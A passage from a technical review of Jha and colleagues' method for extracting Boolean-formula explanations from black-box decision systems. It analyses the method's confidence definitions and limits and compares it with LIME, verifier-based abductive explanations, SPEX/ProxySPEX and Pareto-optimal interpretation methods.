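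Jha's 2019 slides add examples, including photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a classifier. They also compare the method's output, only visually, with that of integrated gradients, which scores each pixel by how strongly the network's output responds to it as a blank image gradually turns into the real one.

According to the slides, the planner's vocabulary has 2,500 variables, of which up to four are relevant, and the running time is under three minutes. Jha and Lincoln repeat these figures in a later set of slides, *On Computing Relevant Parameters of Decision Functions*. They also propose asking whether race influenced a loan decision or why a network's defences blocked an address, but report no results for either.

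Jha also states in his slides that the method "scales to ~200 variables". The 177 obstacles are within that limit, but the 576 pixel blocks and the 2,500 grid cells exceed it. The number of queries is unlikely to cause this limit, since with binary search it grows slowly with the size of the vocabulary.

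## What the formula guarantees, and how other methods compare

### Two meanings of confidence

In Jha and colleagues' article, a confidence κ of 0.9 can mean two things. Under Definition 2, the formula must match the oracle at least 90% of the time when every variable is set to true or false at random. Under Definition 4, the learner must find the exact formula with probability 0.9. The article's discussion of related work fits Definition 4 better, since it describes the goal as "the exact Boolean formula with probabilistic confidence, and not its approximation".

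The rate of agreement is a much weaker requirement. Suppose the true rule is a conjunction of four variables. It is true on one input in 16, so the constant formula "false" agrees with it on 15/16 of all inputs, or about 94%. "False" is therefore an acceptable explanation under Definition 2 at κ = 0.9, although it mentions none of the four variables, but it is wrong under Definition 4. With k = 4, Algorithm 1 draws 37 samples before it treats a function as constant. The chance that all 37 are negative is (15/16)³⁷, so the algorithm would return "false" in about 9% of runs.

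Definition 2 is weaker still for sufficient explanations. It requires φ_R ⇒ φ_Q to hold with probability κ, and an implication is true whenever its left side is false. In the taxi example, the planner always uses the bridge when the formula "no heavy traffic, no accident, rain, and a battery less than half full" is true, so the formula is always wrong as a reason for avoiding the bridge. It still passes at κ = 0.9 because it is false on 15 of every 16 inputs. The constant "false" passes at any confidence because it implies everything.

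Two changes to the definition would exclude both formulae. It could be based on how often the inquiry's statement holds among only the inputs on which the formula is true. It could also require the formula to be true in the case the user is asking about.

Learning theorists usually treat error and confidence separately. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses ε for the permitted error and δ for the permitted probability of failure. In these terms, Definition 2 sets ε to 1 − κ and leaves out δ, while Definition 4 sets ε to zero and δ to 1 − κ. In one set of experiments, Torfah and colleagues set both ε and δ to 0.05, so with 95% probability the explanation's error is at most five percentage points above that of the best one available. For one of their test systems, this took 333 random queries, a number that assumes some explanation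 of the permitted form matches the system exactly. Without that assumption, their formula gives about 14,000.

### One decision or the whole rule

Jha's 2019 slides present the method as a way to explain a single decision, but the definitions do not refer to any particular input. A necessary and sufficient explanation describes the whole rule, which for the taxi is "heavy traffic or an accident on the ramp". That explanation is correct every day, but a passenger who asks about today's route also wants to know which of the two happened.

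A sufficient explanation is closer to what the passenger wants, provided its conditions hold today. Algorithm 1 starts from random inputs, so it does not ensure this. On a day with an accident but no heavy traffic, it could return "heavy traffic". If the algorithm started from the actual situation and fixed each variable it found at its actual value, every condition in the result would be true of that situation. Jha and colleagues started from the real case in two of their studies, using the original door movements in one and the misread digit in the other, but neither the definitions nor Algorithm 1 requires this.

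If there is both heavy traffic and an accident today, either one is a sufficient explanation. The method returns whichever its search finds first. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot yet find several valid explanations for one question.

### Missing variables, linked variables and noise

Jha and colleagues also describe two possible outcomes if the vocabulary leaves out a variable that matters. Algorithm 3, which builds the formula, may collect labels that no formula over the relevant variables can fit, which shows that the vocabulary is incomplete. Or exactly one formula may fit the labels but be wrong, which they call very unlikely in practice.

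As printed, however, Algorithm 3 cannot produce the contradiction if it allows every formula over the relevant variables. Two labels contradict each other only if they differ while the relevant variables have the same values. The algorithm never queries the same combination twice, because it picks inputs on which two candidate formulae disagree, and the candidates agree on every combination already queried. Some formula therefore always fits the labels, so if a relevant variable is missing, the algorithm returns a wrong formula without warning. A program could catch some conflicts by also keeping the labels from the search for relevant variables.

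Sometimes the labels don't conflict even though the vocabulary lacks a relevant variable. Suppose the taxi's vocabulary leaves out accidents, and the simulator keeps the ramp in its current state. If the ramp is clear, every label fits "heavy traffic". If there has been an accident, the planner avoids the bridge in every run, and the method returns "always true".

Jha and colleagues' remedy is to put every variable that might be useful into the vocabulary, since the number of queries grows only logarithmically with its size. This holds for binary search but not for the random walk. But a larger vocabulary is more likely to contain propositions that depend on each other. If "it is rush hour" and "the toll is at its peak rate" are always either both true or both false, no real input changes one without the other. Neither then counts as relevant under the method's definition, even if the planner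 reacts to the toll. The sample-size formula would also need a new proof, because it assumes that the variables are independent.

Setting variables at random can also produce unrealistic inputs. Jha and colleagues reply that they use the uniform distribution only to estimate the probability of finding the correct explanation, not to model how people use the system. This is a good answer when the search succeeds, because an exact formula is right on every input, however often that input occurs. It does not make the rate of agreement a reliable measure of accuracy in use, since a formula that is right on 90% of random inputs could still be wrong in most of the situations that occur when a taxi is driving.

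Unrealistic inputs can make the search itself fail. If each cell of the 50 × 50 grid holds an obstacle with probability ½, and the planner moves only horizontally and vertically, a path between opposite corners rarely exists. Nearly every sample would then be positive for "the path does not go through Z", and the search would probably stop before it found any relevant cell. Removing obstacles from a real map, as Jha and colleagues seem to have done, avoids this.

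Jha and his coauthors leave non-deterministic systems to future work. Binary search is fragile in such systems because each label decides which half of the variables to keep. If 5% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, a search of 12 queries has a 46% chance of at least one error, and a single error can lead it to an irrelevant variable. Running each query five times and taking the majority label would reduce that chance to about 1.4%, but would require 60 runs instead of 12.

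### Scores and proofs

LIME returns scores instead of a formula. The simple model it fits is a weighted sum of a few features, and it gives more weight to samples close to the original input. For the taxi, if all samples count equally, the best such sum is

0.25 + 0.5 r₁ + 0.5 r₂,

where each proposition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The scores correctly show that traffic and accidents matter equally and that nothing else does. But they do not show that either one is enough on its own, which the formula r₁ ∨ r₂ makes clear. LIME has the advantage when many features each matter a little, since an exact formula would then be too long to read. It does not guarantee that the features it selects are sufficient for the decision.

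Logic-based methods do offer that guarantee, but they need access to the model. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. An input may have several abductive explanations. Unlike Jha and colleagues' sufficient explanation, each is always true of that input and contains no unnecessary feature values.

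To find one, a program starts with all features fixed at their actual values and releases them one at a time. After each release, a verifier checks whether any values of the free features could change the prediction. If so, the program fixes the feature it just released again. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the check with a small network with three inputs. When the second and third inputs are fixed, the predicted class scores between 46 and 55 and its rival between 15 and 22 for every permitted value of the first, so the second and third are sufficient. Releasing the second as well shows that the third alone is sufficient.

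This takes one verification per feature, and each can be very slow on a large network. Bassan and colleagues speed it up by merging neurons that behave alike. They construct the smaller network so that its output ranges enclose those of the original, which means that any explanation sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the small network is too coarse to settle a question, they split some of the neurons again. They compared the results with those of Anchors and SIS, two methods that judge sufficiency from samples, on 100 images from each of three collections:

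| Images | Anchors: sufficient | SIS: sufficient | Bassan and colleagues: sufficient | Bassan and colleagues: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 25% | 22% | 100% | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 3% | 0% | 100% | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 17% | 6% | 100% | 10,235 s |

Anchors took about a second or less per image. A single exception among all permitted changes makes an explanation insufficient, so its low scores do not mean that its explanations usually fail. The proofs cover only changes within a set distance of the original image. Still, the comparison suggests that any method that infers sufficiency from samples, including Jha and colleagues', can wrongly judge an explanation to be sufficient.

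The proofs also cast some doubt on the assumption that explanations are short. When Bassan and colleagues stopped their program after 100 seconds, its explanations for MNIST digits contained 204 of the 784 pixels on average, although more time would have shortened some of them.

### Sparsity in language models

More recent research has measured a related kind of sparsity in language models. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, hide some of the words in a text, run the model, and record a number, such as how strongly it rates a film review as positive. They then write that number as a sum over sets of words:

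f = Σ F(S) · (−1)^(number of words in S left visible).

F(S) measures the effect of the interaction among the words in S. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" have a joint effect that separate scores for the two words miss. The taxi's rule can take the same form:

r₁ ∨ r₂ = ¾ − ¼(−1)^r₁ − ¼(−1)^r₂ − ¼(−1)^(r₁ + r₂).

Only four of its 32 possible terms are non-zero. SPEX assumes that few terms are large. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which words to hide, so that it can find the large terms from the outputs without searching every set of words.

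Kang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the model's output each explanation reproduced when they hid words at random. A score of 1 is perfect. These are their averages for film reviews of different lengths:

| Words in the review | Interactions found | SPEX score | LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
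| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

For the longest reviews, 82 interactions are a tiny fraction of the more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. But they leave 29% of the variation unexplained, which may come from many small interactions that SPEX did not find. SPEX can also take around 40,000 runs of the model for a single long review.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that strong interactions tend to build on smaller ones. When they removed one word from a strong interaction, the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs and calculates the interactions from the trees. About 200 interactions were enough to match the accuracy of the full set, both for film reviews and for matching images with captions.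 *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits trees first but uses them to directly calculate the scores a user wants, avoiding a computationally heavy conversion.

These measurements used small models, with at most eight billion parameters. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives newer evidence of the same pattern, in which the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduce a language model's outputs on masked inputs with little error.

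These results support a weaker assumption than the one Jha and colleagues make. A function with 82 interactions of two or three words each could involve well over a hundred different words. SPEX can handle such a function, but an exact search for a k-sparse formula would be infeasible with k that large. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers do not cite Jha's work, and their search methods come from signal processing and coding theory.

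Interactions can also help diagnose mistakes. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SPEX found that a combination of four words, the two mentions of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", pushed it towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the familiar version too closely.

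### A choice of explanations

OpenAlex, an open index of research, listed only about 20 citations for Jha and colleagues' article in late 2025. Torfah and colleagues class the method with those that return a single explanation and don't let the user choose between accuracy and simplicity. This matters most when the exact formula is long, because a user might prefer a short one that is right 90% of the time.

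They instead compute all the Pareto-optimal explanations, meaning those for which no other explanation is better on one measure without being worse on the other. They use decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin, and they limit the number of nodes. They give a solver strict rules that define a valid diagram, and rewards for each sampled input the diagram labels correctly, each node it leaves unused, and propositions the user prefers. The solver returns the diagram with the highest total reward. The program then looks for more accurate diagrams that are less simple, and for simpler ones that are less accurate, until none are left.

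One test system decides whether an aircraft can trust its camera to keep it on the centreline of a runway. Torfah and colleagues show three of the diagrams they found for it:

| Accuracy | Simplicity score | What the diagram uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.95 | time of day |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | time of day and starting position |
| 0.94 | 0.71 | time of day, starting position and clouds |

According to the middle diagram, the camera is reliable at any hour if the aircraft starts within half a metre of the centreline, and between 8 am and noon if it starts within 2.5 metres. Adding clouds raises accuracy by four points but makes the diagram considerably more complicated.

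The full guarantee is hard to provide for large problems. The three test systems had between three and six propositions, compared with 177 in Jha and colleagues' path-planning study, and the slowest diagram took more than 20 minutes to find. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) therefore offer a weaker guarantee in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*. They first use a heuristic search to find good candidates, then use a satisfiability solver to check that no explanation is better than a candidate by a small margin. An explanation that is better by more than the margin could still exist, but in their tests the results closely matched those of methods with the full guarantee.

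Jha included logical rule extraction in TRINITY, his research programme on trust, resilience and interpretability in AI. He later worked on feature attribution, the family of scoring methods that includes integrated gradients.
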